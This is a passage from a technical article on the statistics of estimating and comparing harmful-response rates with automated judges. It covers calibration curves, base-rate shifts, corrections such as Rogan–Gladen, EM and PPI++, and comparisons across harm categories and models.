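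Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues tried a standard correction that estimates each criterion's base rate from its scores and rescales the probabilities to match. It brought the estimated total to within 4% of the true total, but raised the median error from 28.7% to 66.7%. They recommend checking calibration separately for each criterion. An evaluator who uses one curve to report rates for ten kinds of harm would likewise need labelled responses for each kind, because the curve could fit the pooled responses well even if all ten rates were wrong.

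## What must stay the same when a judge is used on new data

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often label one set of responses and then run the judge on later, unlabelled sets. An estimate for the new data is right only if some property of the judge's scores has stayed the same. Wu and Resnick compare two assumptions about which property that is.

### Two ways to reuse old labels

An evaluator can assume that the calibration curve is stable. Under this assumption, if 15% of the responses that scored 0.4 in the old data were harmful, then 15% of those that score 0.4 in the new data are harmful too, even if the number of responses with that score changes. Averaging calibrated probabilities requires this stability whenever the new data come from a different population.

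The alternative is to assume that harmful and harmless responses each get the same distribution of scores as before, and that only the proportions of the two have changed. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a weaker assumption, because it requires only that the share of each group reaching the threshold stays the same.

A mixture model uses the whole distribution of scores. Suppose a judge gave low, medium and high scores to 10%, 30% and 60% of the harmful responses in the labelled data, and to 70%, 20% and 10% of the harmless ones. The evaluator tries every harmful rate from 0 to 100% and keeps the one whose predicted distribution is closest to that of the new data. If 58% of the new scores are low, 22% medium and 20% high, the estimated harmful rate is 20%, which predicts exactly those percentages. Real data rarely match any rate exactly, so the evaluator also has to choose how to measure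 the distance between distributions.

Evaluators have good reason to expect the true rate to change. Lee and colleagues point out that human-labelled sets are usually collected in advance and then kept, while test responses arrive in batches whose true rates may differ.

### How the data arise

Wu and Resnick link each assumption to a causal story. In some data, the label comes first and shapes the text, so the distribution of scores within each label is stable. For example, customers decide whether they recommend a product before they write a review. If more customers come to like the product, there will be more positive reviews, but they will read much as positive reviews did before, and a classifier will give them the same spread of scores. The same applies to diseases, which come before the symptoms they cause.

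In other data, the text comes first and readers then label it. For example, whether shoppers find a review helpful depends on its length, photos and tone. Most safety labels are assigned this way, since people apply a criterion to a finished response.

Wu and Resnick show that the calibration curve can change even if people would label every response exactly as before and the judge would give it the same score. A stable curve also requires the mix of texts behind each score to stay much the same. Suppose two kinds of response score 0.4: vague advice with a warning, of which 10% is harmful, and fiction with instructions hidden in it, of which 60% is harmful. If 90% of the responses at that score are vague advice, the calibrated probability is 0.15. If a new model writes more fiction and the split becomes even, the probability rises to 0.35.

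### Why both assumptions rarely hold together

Let $f_1(s)$ be the share of harmful responses that get score $s$, and $f_0(s)$ the share of harmless ones. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives

$$\frac{c(s)}{1-c(s)} = \frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}\cdot\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

The left side depends only on the calibration curve. The right side is the product of the score distributions and the base rate, so if the base rate changes, the curve or the distributions must change too.

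If 20% of 10,000 responses are harmful, and a judge gives a certain score to 200 of the 2,000 harmful responses (10%) and 200 of the 8,000 harmless ones (2.5%), then a response with that score has a 0.5 probability of being harmful. If the base rate falls to 5% while the score distributions for harmful and harmless responses stay the same, 50 of the 500 harmful responses and about 238 of the 9,500 harmless ones get that score, so the probability falls to about 0.17.

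For the score to mean a 0.5 probability of harm at the lower base rate, harmful responses would have to be 19 times as likely as harmless ones to get it, so the score distributions would have to change. The two assumptions are compatible only if the base rate hasn't changed or if harmful and harmless responses never share a score, which would take a perfect judge. People usually measure a rate again because they think it may have changed, so they have to choose between the assumptions. Both can also be false, for example if labelers have become stricter.

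### Adjusting probabilities to a new base rate

If the score distributions are stable and the new base rate is known, the evaluator can update the old probabilities:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\theta_{\text{new}}/(1-\theta_{\text{new}})}{\theta_{\text{old}}/(1-\theta_{\text{old}})}.$$

With prior adjustment, when the base rate falls from 20% to 5%, the odds at every score shrink to 21% of their old value, so a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.17 and a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.65.

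On the log-odds scale, the adjustment adds the same amount to every score. Platt scaling can do this by changing its offset $b$, but temperature scaling cannot, because it has no offset. In tests on medical images, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that temperature scaling was not enough when the class shares changed, while a method with an offset, fitted with weights that reflected the new shares, stayed well calibrated.

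The probability that a classifier's score represents can depend heavily on the base rate. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the scores of Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, are normalised against a dataset that is half toxic. Suppose the scores were perfectly calibrated on that dataset, and that toxic and non-toxic comments each kept the same score distribution elsewhere. Among comments of which 10% are toxic, a score of 0.9 would then correspond to only a 50% probability of toxicity.

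The formula needs the new base rate, which is normally what the evaluator is trying to find. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) estimates it from the unlabelled data with an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm averages the probabilities to get a provisional base rate, adjusts the probabilities to that rate, and repeats both steps until the rate stops changing.

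For example, Lee and colleagues' judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 25% of the responses in the labelled sample were harmful, the calibrated probability of harm is 0.5 for a flagged response and 0.045 for any other. If the true rate of harmful responses in the new data is 50%, the judge flags 60% of all responses.

- Averaging the old probabilities gives 31.8%.
- Adjusting them to a base rate of 31.8% raises them to 0.58 and 0.06, and their average is 37.5%.
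- Another round gives 41.7%, and further rounds approach 50%.

Ordinary averaging would have given 31.8%. When there are only two possible scores, the procedure's final estimate equals the Rogan–Gladen estimate. With more scores, the procedure finds the mixture of the two score distributions that makes the new scores most likely.

Saerens and colleagues tested EM and the corrected count with a neural network trained on 500 examples of each class from an artificial dataset. When 10% of the test items were positive, EM estimated 14.7% and the corrected count 18.1%. When 90% were positive, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. On three medical datasets with a true rate of 20%, EM's estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8%, and the corrected count's from 21.5% to 31.3%.

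The comparison probably makes EM look better than it should. Saerens and colleagues measured the network's error rates on its own training examples, where a classifier usually looks more accurate than it is, so the correction to the count would have been too small. They also varied the base rate by choosing test items according to their labels, which keeps the score distributions stable. EM can do much worse when those distributions change. A similar correction more than doubled the median error in the SignalCount study.

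Saerens and colleagues also provide a likelihood-ratio test for whether the base rate has changed. In their artificial data, it detected every real change and raised no false alarms. But the test assumes that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. If a new model writes longer responses that the judge scores higher, the test may indicate a change in the base rate when there was none.

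### What happens when the assumption is wrong

Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier. For each combination, they generated 20,000 labelled items as the old data and 20,000 as the new. They fitted a calibration curve to at most 2,000 of the old items, then estimated the new rate twice, once by averaging and once with a mixture model.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True rate, old data | True rate, new data | Averaging | Mixture model |
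|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Each method was accurate when its own assumption held, even with the weak classifier. When the assumption failed, errors stayed within a few points with the strong classifier but not with the weak one. The 95% intervals for the two worst estimates, 22.6% to 25.7% and 91.8% to 100%, were both far from the true values because they account only for the random choice of items to label. A check on the old data would not have revealed the problem either, since averaging had estimated the old rate to within about one point in all four cases.

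The two errors go in opposite directions. When the score distributions are stable, averaging the old probabilities over the new data gives, in expectation,

$$\theta_{\text{old}} + k\,(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

where $k$ is the average calibrated probability of the true positives in the old data minus that of the true negatives. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Averaging therefore registers only a fraction $k$ of any real change, because each probability still has the old base rate built into it. In Wu and Resnick's simulation, the true rate rose by 40 points and the weak classifier's average by about four.

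A method that assumes stable score distributions undoes this damping, in effect by dividing the observed change by $k$. If the calibration curve was the stable property instead, there was no damping, and the division exaggerates the change. Bella and colleagues' rescaled average exaggerates it in this way when the probabilities are calibrated, and mixture models behave similarly.

For the three-group judge of the previous section, $k$ is 0.31. Suppose the true rate doubles from 3.9% to 7.8%. If the score distributions stayed the same, averaging would give an estimate of 5.1%. If the curve stayed the same instead, the rescaled average would give 16.5%.

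The 98% estimate is an extreme case. The weak classifier's calibrated probability rose only from about 27% at a score of 0 to 38% at a score of 1. In the new data, the share of items from the higher-scoring of two groups rose from 20% to 60%, but this raised the true rate by two points. The mixture model could fit such a large shift in scores only by estimating that nearly every item was positive. Averaging the probabilities from the same calibration curve always gives a rate between about 27% and 38%, which helped here but would hide a real rise in the true rate to 60%.

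### Toxic comments on three platforms in 2022

Wu and Resnick then used both methods on real data to estimate what share of comments on news stories people would find toxic on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in each week of 2022. For each of 15,564 stories, they took the same number of comments from each platform, so that a platform would not look more toxic just because controversial stories drew more comments there.

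The judge was Perspective API, and all the human labels were for comments posted in August 2021. Five crowdworkers read each of 3,460 comments, about 1,150 from each of three platforms, and the majority decided whether it was toxic. Wu and Resnick fitted a separate calibration curve for each platform. On every platform, fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic. The share was highest on YouTube, so a single curve for all the platforms would have been wrong.

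The estimated rates for 2022 were 12.93% on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. But towards the end of the year, Twitter/X was more toxic than Reddit if the calibration curves were stable, and less toxic if the score distributions were stable instead. Sampling error was small compared with the effect of this assumption, so more comments would not have settled the order. The research team ranks YouTube consistently worst and Reddit consistently best on its page about the University of Michigan's *H|O|T Speech Metric*, which covers hateful, offensive and toxic comments. The method described there uses a calibration curve, so the ranking of Reddit and Twitter/X depends on that choice.

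The judge also changed during the study. Wu and Resnick found that, starting in May 2022, Perspective API returned much lower scores for many comments. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) write in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that the API appears to have been updated without formal notice to users. In February 2023 they rescored a public set of about 100,000 prompts for language models, and 11,676 scored above 0.5, down from 21,744 in the scores published in 2020. They also rescored old outputs from the 37 models in HELM, a language model benchmark. One model moved from 35th place to 23rd for toxicity, although its text was the same.

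A changed judge can break both assumptions, because the same text gets a different score. The human labels can still be used if the evaluator has kept the text. Wu and Resnick scored the August 2021 comments with the new version of the judge and fitted new curves using the existing labels.

That repair will soon be impossible with Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. After that, researchers can still run a different judge on their old labelled comments, but they can't get Perspective scores for new ones. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that people can keep studying its behaviour.

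### Checking which assumption fits

The version change gave Wu and Resnick some evidence about the assumptions. Averaging gave similar rates before and after May 2022, slightly higher on Reddit and YouTube and slightly lower on Twitter/X, but the mixture model's estimates fell sharply as soon as the scores did. A sudden and lasting drop in real toxicity then is unlikely, so Wu and Resnick think the assumption of a stable calibration curve suits these data better.

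They suggest making this comparison deliberately, with two independent judges. The evaluator calibrates both judges on the same human-labelled sample, then applies both methods to each judge's scores on the new data. If the judges agree under one method and disagree under the other, the first method's assumption is more plausible. In the simulations with stable score distributions, for example, the mixture model gave 60.2% with the strong classifier and 60.5% with the weak one, whereas averaging gave 52.6% and 23.9%.

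But the test is biased towards averaging. Two useless judges would have identical averages, because both would assign every response a probability equal to the old base rate. Two equally weak judges would also have fairly close averages, since both would stay near that rate. The same bias weakens the evidence from the two versions of Perspective API. Agreement between averages is stronger evidence when one judge is much better than the other, or when both averages are far from the old rate.

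Wu and Resnick consider the lack of guidance on choosing an assumption the biggest limitation of their work. The more reliable check they propose is to label a fresh sample of the new data and see what has stayed the same. This doesn't always take many labels. In the earlier example, a response with a given score had a 0.5 probability of being harmful if the calibration curve was stable and 0.17 if the score distributions were. Among 50 freshly labelled responses with that score, people would find about 25 harmful ones in the first case and about 9 in the second, a difference too large to be chance. If a property has stayed the same between the old data and one new dataset, it is reasonable to assume that it will also hold for other datasets collected in a similar way.

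An evaluator with only one new dataset can use a fresh random sample alone, without either assumption. Reusing the old labels saves work mainly when there are many datasets, such as Wu and Resnick's 52 weeks of data from each platform.

Some platforms label a fresh sample every day, as Facebook did with human readers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a cheaper version, in which a language model labels each day's sample using an expert-reviewed prompt. The platform compares the model's labels with a "gold set" of reference labels and can correct the daily rate for the model's errors. This correction again requires a stability assumption, that the error rate measured on the gold set also holds for each new day's content.

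## Comparing rates across harm categories and models

Evaluators often report a separate rate for each harm category or model, so that readers can see where a model is weakest or which model is safest. Those conclusions depend on differences between rates, and a difference has its own error. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, writes this error as

$$\text{measured difference} - \text{true difference} = b_A - b_B,$$

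where $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the biases of the two measured rates. If a judge makes both rates ten points too high, their difference is exactly right. If it makes one rate five points too high and the other five points too low, each may look acceptable, but the difference is off by ten points.

The examples below assume that everyone agrees which category each response belongs to.

### Equal errors make differences smaller

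Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 in every category, so that $J$ is 0.8. If 5% of the responses in one category are harmful and 20% in another, the judge will flag 14% and 26% on average. The measured difference is 12 points instead of 15, and the second category's rate appears to be less than twice the first's when it is actually four times as high.

The expected count is $(1-Sp) + J\theta$, so subtracting one category's count from another's removes $1-Sp$ and leaves $J$ times the true difference. With a $J$ of 0.2, the 15-point difference would shrink to 3 points. The order of the categories stays the same on average as long as $J$ is positive, but chance can reverse a small difference more easily than a large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point difference at the 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 72 responses per category with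 a perfect judge and about 170 with the judge in this example.

Dividing the measured difference by $J$ corrects it, so a measured difference of 12 with a $J$ of 0.8 becomes 12/0.8 = 15. Fiedler points out that specificity affects this calculation only through $J$. An evaluator who wants to claim that one category is four times as bad as another needs both corrected rates, because the difference alone doesn't determine their ratio.

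All of this assumes that the judge makes the same errors in every category, which is doubtful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six language models as judges on about 350 safety prompts in six languages and found them less reliable on subjective criteria and in nuanced or regulated harm categories. The study had no reference answers, so it measured how consistently the judges agreed with themselves and each other, not how often they were right. But a judge that gives the same response two different labels must be wrong at least once, so greater inconsistency in some categories suggests that error rates differ between categories.

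### The same calibration curve with a different mix of scores

Now suppose the judge's scores are perfectly calibrated in every category. Each response gets a score of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9, and the categories differ only in how many responses get each score.

| Category | Share scoring 0.1 | Share scoring 0.4 | Share scoring 0.9 | True rate | Count at 0.5 | Count at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
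| A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 18.5% | 5% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 30% | 37% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 70% | 0% | 31% | 0% | 70% |

Category B's true harm rate is twice A's, but with a threshold of 0.5 it looks six times as high. Category C could be something like medical advice, where most of the risky responses are borderline and none gets a high score. Its true rate is well above A's, but its measured rate at 0.5 is zero. At 0.3, C appears to have the highest rate of the three, although B's true rate is higher. No threshold puts the three categories in the right order.

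Wu and Resnick explain that this happens because a threshold replaces the calibration curve with a step. With a threshold of 0.5, each response that scores 0.4 counts as 0 instead of 0.4. This lowers the rate by 6 points for A, 4 for B and 28 for C.

Averaging the calibrated scores gives the true rate in all three categories, and it needs no extra labels because the same calibration curve applies to each. Correcting the counts with a single sensitivity and specificity doesn't work, because the judge's sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 is 24% in A, 73% in B and 0% in C, even though the curve is the same. If the evaluator estimated sensitivity and specificity from a pooled sample with equal numbers from each category, the Rogan–Gladen estimates would be about 10% for A, 82% for B and 0% for C.

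A filter can change the mix of scores in the same way. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pinterest removed items that scored 0.70 or more for one kind of content. A rate computed by counting items at a threshold of 0.70 would have fallen to about zero, because the filter removed the same items that the threshold counts. The rate based on reference labels from a language model fell only from 3.61% to 2.91%. An evaluator would have the same problem when testing a chatbot whose output filter uses the evaluator's own judge and threshold, because the count would be zero however many harmful responses the filter missed.

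When Pinterest averaged calibrated probabilities, the estimated rate fell from 3.81% to 2.78%. This drop of 1.03 points was in the right direction but about 50% larger than the 0.70-point drop measured with reference labels. For a second kind of content, where the filter removed everything that scored 0.10 or more, averaging gave a drop of 0.49 points, compared with 0.31 from the reference labels. The reference drops have margins of error of roughly 0.28 and 0.15 points, so chance could explain part of the excess. Another possible cause is the calibration curve, which Pinterest had fitted to traffic from the whole platform. If high scores were less reliable on the part of the site where the experiment ran, removing high-scoring items would lower the true rate by less than the curve predicted.

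In a second experiment, Pinterest changed only the look of an icon, and neither method found a significant difference.

### One curve for categories that need two

A calibration curve fitted to all categories together can produce the same estimated rate for two categories whose true rates differ. Suppose two categories are the same size. In each, half of the responses are harmless and score zero, and the other half all get the same middling score. If 30% of the middling-score responses are harmful in the first category and 70% in the second, the true rates are 15% and 35%.

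An evaluator who fits one curve to labels from both categories will give every response with the middling score a probability of 0.5, because half of those responses are harmful when the categories are combined. The average probability is then 25% in both categories, so the 20-point gap between them disappears. Counting the responses above a threshold doesn't reveal the gap either, because any threshold flags the same share of each category.

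The combined data doesn't reveal the errors in individual categories, because the estimated overall rate of 25% is correct and exactly half of the responses with a probability of 0.5 are harmful. On the data used to fit it, a binned curve's errors always cancel across categories when weighted by category size, so if the estimated rate for one category is too high, the rate for another must be too low. SignalCount's shared curve gave estimates that were too high for rare criteria and too low for common ones.

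If the categories also have different mixes of scores, averaging with a shared curve can reverse their order. If 60% of responses in the first category and 30% in the second get the middling score, the true rates become 18% and 21%. The pooled probability for that score is 0.43, so averaging gives 26% and 13%. The first category's estimated rate is twice the second's, even though its true rate is lower.

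### Judges whose errors depend on the model

The same problems arise when comparing models, because each model has its own style and a judge may find some styles harder to label than others. In Chouldechova and colleagues' earlier example, a judge that was 80% accurate on two equally vulnerable systems gave them average rates of 60% and 46%. A reader would conclude that the first system is much easier to attack, but the gap comes entirely from differences in the judge's errors.

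As with a single rate, more data only makes the false conclusion look stronger. With 1,000 responses from each system, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 10 to 18 points. A judge with the same accuracy could even produce rates of 70% and 30% if its only errors were false alarms on one system and misses on the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues collect several signs that this happens in practice. The developers of one set of jailbreaks noticed that both of their judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and that other models rarely set off such false alarms. Attack methods can also cause false alarms. Some add nonsense strings to a prompt, which may make a model hallucinate, and common judges tend to mistake certain hallucinated responses for successful attacks.

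Changing the judge can also change which model looks safer. In the jailbreak developers' own results, a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. At least one of these judges must have been badly wrong about at least one of the models, but the rates alone cannot show which. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and each attack method, which they say jailbreaking studies rarely do.

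*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a language-model judge's hate speech labels with human labels on 100 texts from each of nine models. The judge agreed with the human labels on 788 of the 900 texts (87.6%), but agreement varied considerably between models. On an older set of texts, where agreement was 86.4%, the judge's most common mistake was to label harmless text as hateful, which would usually make rates too high.

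Crayton measured how much such errors change a comparison between prompts given to the same models. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer's $F_1$ was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 1 in 38 under one prompt to 7 in 21 under another. The samples were small, and a test could not rule out equal false positive rates ($p = 0.11$).

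Crayton got clearer evidence from a direct test of 300 cases in which the same model had received two different follow-ups to the same answer, one asking it to reconsider and the other expressing confidence in its knowledge. Measured with the scorer, the expression of confidence raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. With the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The scorer therefore overstated the effect by 7.0 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8. Two other comparisons kept their direction, although one shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0.

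The reference labels in Crayton's study came from another language model, Mistral Large 3. They show that two automatic methods can disagree about a comparison while agreeing on most individual responses, but not which method is closer to human judgement.

### When a shared correction makes the comparison worse

An evaluator who has already labelled one model's responses may want to use the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that model to correct the count for another. Fiedler derives the error this causes. If model A's count is corrected with error rates from model B, the estimate for A is off by

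$$\frac{\theta_A\,(Se_A - Se_B) - (1-\theta_A)(Sp_A - Sp_B)}{J_B}.$$

Suppose 20% of model A's responses are harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 on A, and a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 on model B. The judge is expected to flag 21% of A's responses, which is close to the true rate. Correcting that figure with B's error rates gives (0.21 − 0.15)/0.8, or 7.5%.

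Fiedler proposes comparing $J$ between models before using the same correction for them, and treating a large difference as a warning. In this example $J$ is 0.8 for both models, so there would be no warning. Fiedler acknowledges that similar values of $J$ are necessary but not sufficient. It is safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

Fiedler's simulations compare two models whose true accuracies differ by five points. When $J$ was 0.3 for both models, the raw difference was too small, as expected. The shared correction became more biased as the second model's $J$ rose. By 0.6, it was further from the truth than the raw difference, and its intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to its nominal 95% coverage throughout.

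Fiedler then tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using the task described earlier in which a judge reads a model's reasoning without its final answer. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen, as if Gemma were a newer model with no labels yet. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the two models. The differences in the table are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

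| Subject | Judge | $J$, Gemma 3 | $J$, Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Raw count | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
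| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

In biology, Gemma was the more accurate model by 4.8 points, but the raw counts put Qwen ahead. The shared correction made this error worse. With Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected estimate put Qwen ahead by 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49, so an evaluator would have been confident that the wrong model was more accurate.

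A shared correction only divides the raw difference by $J$, so it cannot correct a wrong sign. It is suitable only when the raw difference is too small. If the difference is wrong for another reason, dividing by $J$ increases the error. In all eight rows, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw count.

In biology, the evaluator would have noticed a problem from the large gap between the models' values of $J$. In math, the 95% interval for that gap included zero with both judges, so the evaluator would have had no such warning. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by a statistically significant margin when the models were practically equal.

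Correcting each model with its own error rates avoids this bias, but it can leave too much random error. For biology with Mistral Large, separate Rogan–Gladen corrections used twice as many labels and gave a difference of −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53. PPI++ was closer to the true value than the raw count in six of the eight rows. It got the direction of the difference right in biology, but with Mistral Large it overstated Gemma's lead by about ten points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 narrowly excluded the true value.

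The raw count did better than PPI++ in the other two rows because its errors happened to cancel. In law, Mistral Large's labels gave accuracies of 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The estimated difference between them was almost exactly right, but confirming that requires the answer key.

### Separate curves and partial pooling

A separate calibration curve for each category would give the correct rates of 15% and 35% in the earlier example, but each curve would depend on fewer labels. With 100 labelled responses at the middling score in each category, the estimated rate for the first category would have a margin of about ±4.5 points, compared with about ±14 points with ten.

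One compromise is to fit Platt scaling with the same slope $a$ for every category but a separate offset $b$. This adds only one parameter per category and makes the average probability in each category equal the share of harmful labels in that category. It assumes that the categories' calibration curves differ only by a vertical shift on the log-odds scale.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) supports calibrating judges separately for each measure and domain. Simple linear adjustments suited retail conversations, where the judges' scores correlated with people's at above 0.9. But the judges diverged most from people on safety measures, so a calibration that works for other qualities may not be good enough for harm.

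Another compromise is partial pooling, which estimates the share of harmful responses at a given score as a weighted average of the category's own labels and everyone's:

$$\hat c_g = w_g\,\bar y_g + (1-w_g)\,\bar y_{\text{all}}, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v/m_g}.$$

Here $\bar y_g$ is the share of harmful responses among the category's $m_g$ labels at that score, $\bar y_{\text{all}}$ is the share across all categories, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true shares between categories, and $v$ is the variance of a single label. The fewer labels a category has, the more its estimate depends on $\bar y_{\text{all}}$.

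Suppose the true shares at the middling score have a standard deviation of 0.2 around an average of 0.5, and each category has 20 labels at that score. The weight on a category's own labels is then about 0.8. A category with a true share of 0.3 would get an estimate of 0.34 on average, and one with 0.7 would get 0.66. If half of the responses in each category had that score, the estimated rates would be 17% and 33%. This restores 16 of the 20 percentage points of difference that the shared curve removed, with less random error than two separate curves. With 200 labels per category, the weight rises to 0.97 and pooling barely changes the estimates.

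Partial pooling makes the differences between categories smaller on average, and it changes the most unusual categories the most. This is a drawback when the comparison is meant to find the category where a model is most dangerous. Partial pooling also requires an estimate of how much the categories vary, and two or three categories are too few to provide one.

### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes a standard called group-conditional unbiasedness, which requires the average probability in each group to equal the share of positives in that group. When the groups are harm categories, meeting this standard is enough to get every category's rate right in the population that supplied the labels.

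Multicalibration is stricter. The probabilities must be right on average in each group at each value:

$$\mathbb{E}[y - p \mid p = v,\ \text{group } g] = 0 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ and } g.$$

In practice, small deviations from zero are acceptable. A typical algorithm finds a group and a value where the average probability differs from the share of positive labels, shifts those probabilities to match, and repeats. It has to repeat because groups can overlap. For example, a response can belong to both the "fraud" group and the "model B" group, and a shift that corrects the probabilities for one group may make them less accurate for the other.

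Multicalibration, the stricter standard, helps when the mix of scores changes, because errors at different scores that cancel for one model may not cancel for another. Multicalibrated probabilities have almost no such errors within a category, so a change in the mix would not distort the category's estimated rate as long as its calibration curve stayed the same.

Multicalibration covers only the groups that the evaluator names. Suppose every response gets a probability of 0.2, and the true rates are as follows.

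| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 10% | 30% |
| Fraud | 30% | 10% |

When each cell has the same number of responses, both models and both categories have a true rate of 20%. The probabilities are perfectly multicalibrated for these four groups, but every cell of the table would be wrong by ten points. An evaluator who plans to publish the cells has to include each cell as a group too.

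Multicalibration is harder to achieve with more groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every response is its own group. A multicalibrated predictor would then have to give the true probability for each response, and no realistic number of labels would be enough to estimate those probabilities.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to judges that choose the better of two answers, with groups defined by attributes linked to known biases. The method reduced those biases and improved the judges' performance on five datasets. These results are encouraging, but choosing between two answers differs from estimating how often responses are harmful, and rare harms leave far fewer positive labels in each group.

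### What comparisons cost in labels

An evaluator could first check whether one curve is good enough for every category by comparing each category's average probability with the share of its labelled responses that people found harmful. With 50 random labels in a category where the rate is around 20%, the human share has a margin of error of about ±11 points, so the check can detect only large errors. With 400 labels, the margin is about ±4 points. Finding no difference in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that one curve fits every category.

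Checking the judge's error rates also takes many labelled responses. Crayton estimates that an evaluator would need about 20 negative responses per condition to detect a gap in false positive rates of about 31 points, the widest in the study, and about 292 to detect a gap of ten points. A table of ten harm categories and five models has 50 cells, so it would need 14,600 labelled negatives at 292 per cell.

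Corrected comparisons are also imprecise when samples are small. Crayton used 48 labels per prompt to correct the comparison in which the difference was 11.3 points using the scorer and 7.0 using the reference labels. The corrected estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

The labels also have to come from ordinary responses. Crayton collected a second sample that deliberately included many difficult cases. For one prompt, the scorer's precision was 63% in that sample and 97% in the balanced one. Difficult cases help reveal a judge's weaknesses, but error rates measured on them would give the wrong correction for a normal test set.

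The statistical methods can handle judges that favour one side, given suitable labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates judges that score one group higher than people would, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Tests corrected by prediction-powered inference falsely found a difference about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. The simulations included judges whose bias differed between the groups, which applying the same correction to both groups could not have fixed.

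Evaluators can compare two models with fewer labels by giving them the same prompts and having people label both responses. Suppose each model gives a harmful response to 20% of prompts, and both give harmful responses to 15%. With 300 shared prompts, the difference between the models' rates has a margin of error of about ±3.6 points. With 300 separate prompts for each model, the margin would be ±6.4 points, because one model might get more of the difficult prompts. Evaluators using separate prompts would need more than three times as many per model to get the same precision.

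This doesn't help with comparisons between harm categories, since a prompt about weapons has no counterpart about fraud. If the evaluator has too few labels to cover every category, they can combine some categories before looking at the results and publish rates only for the broader groups.

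## When the category is itself assigned by a classifier

Benchmark prompts usually have known categories, but the prompts in a chatbot's logs are unsorted. To report a harmful-output rate for self-harm prompts, an evaluator first needs a topic classifier to find those prompts, and it won't be able to classify some of them with certainty. The evaluator again has to choose between thresholds and probabilities, this time for category membership instead of the outcome. The examples below assume that the harm labels are correct, although any errors in those labels would add to the membership errors.

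Suppose the classifier gives prompt $i$ a calibrated probability $q_i$ of belonging to a category. The thresholded estimator puts each prompt in its likeliest category and computes the share of harmful responses there. The weighted estimator lets each prompt count in every category in proportion to its probability:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i q_i y_i}{\sum_i q_i}.$$

A prompt with a 0.6 probability of being about self-harm adds 0.6 to the denominator of the self-harm rate and, if the response is harmful, 0.6 to the numerator. The remaining 0.4 goes to other categories.

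### An example with two topics

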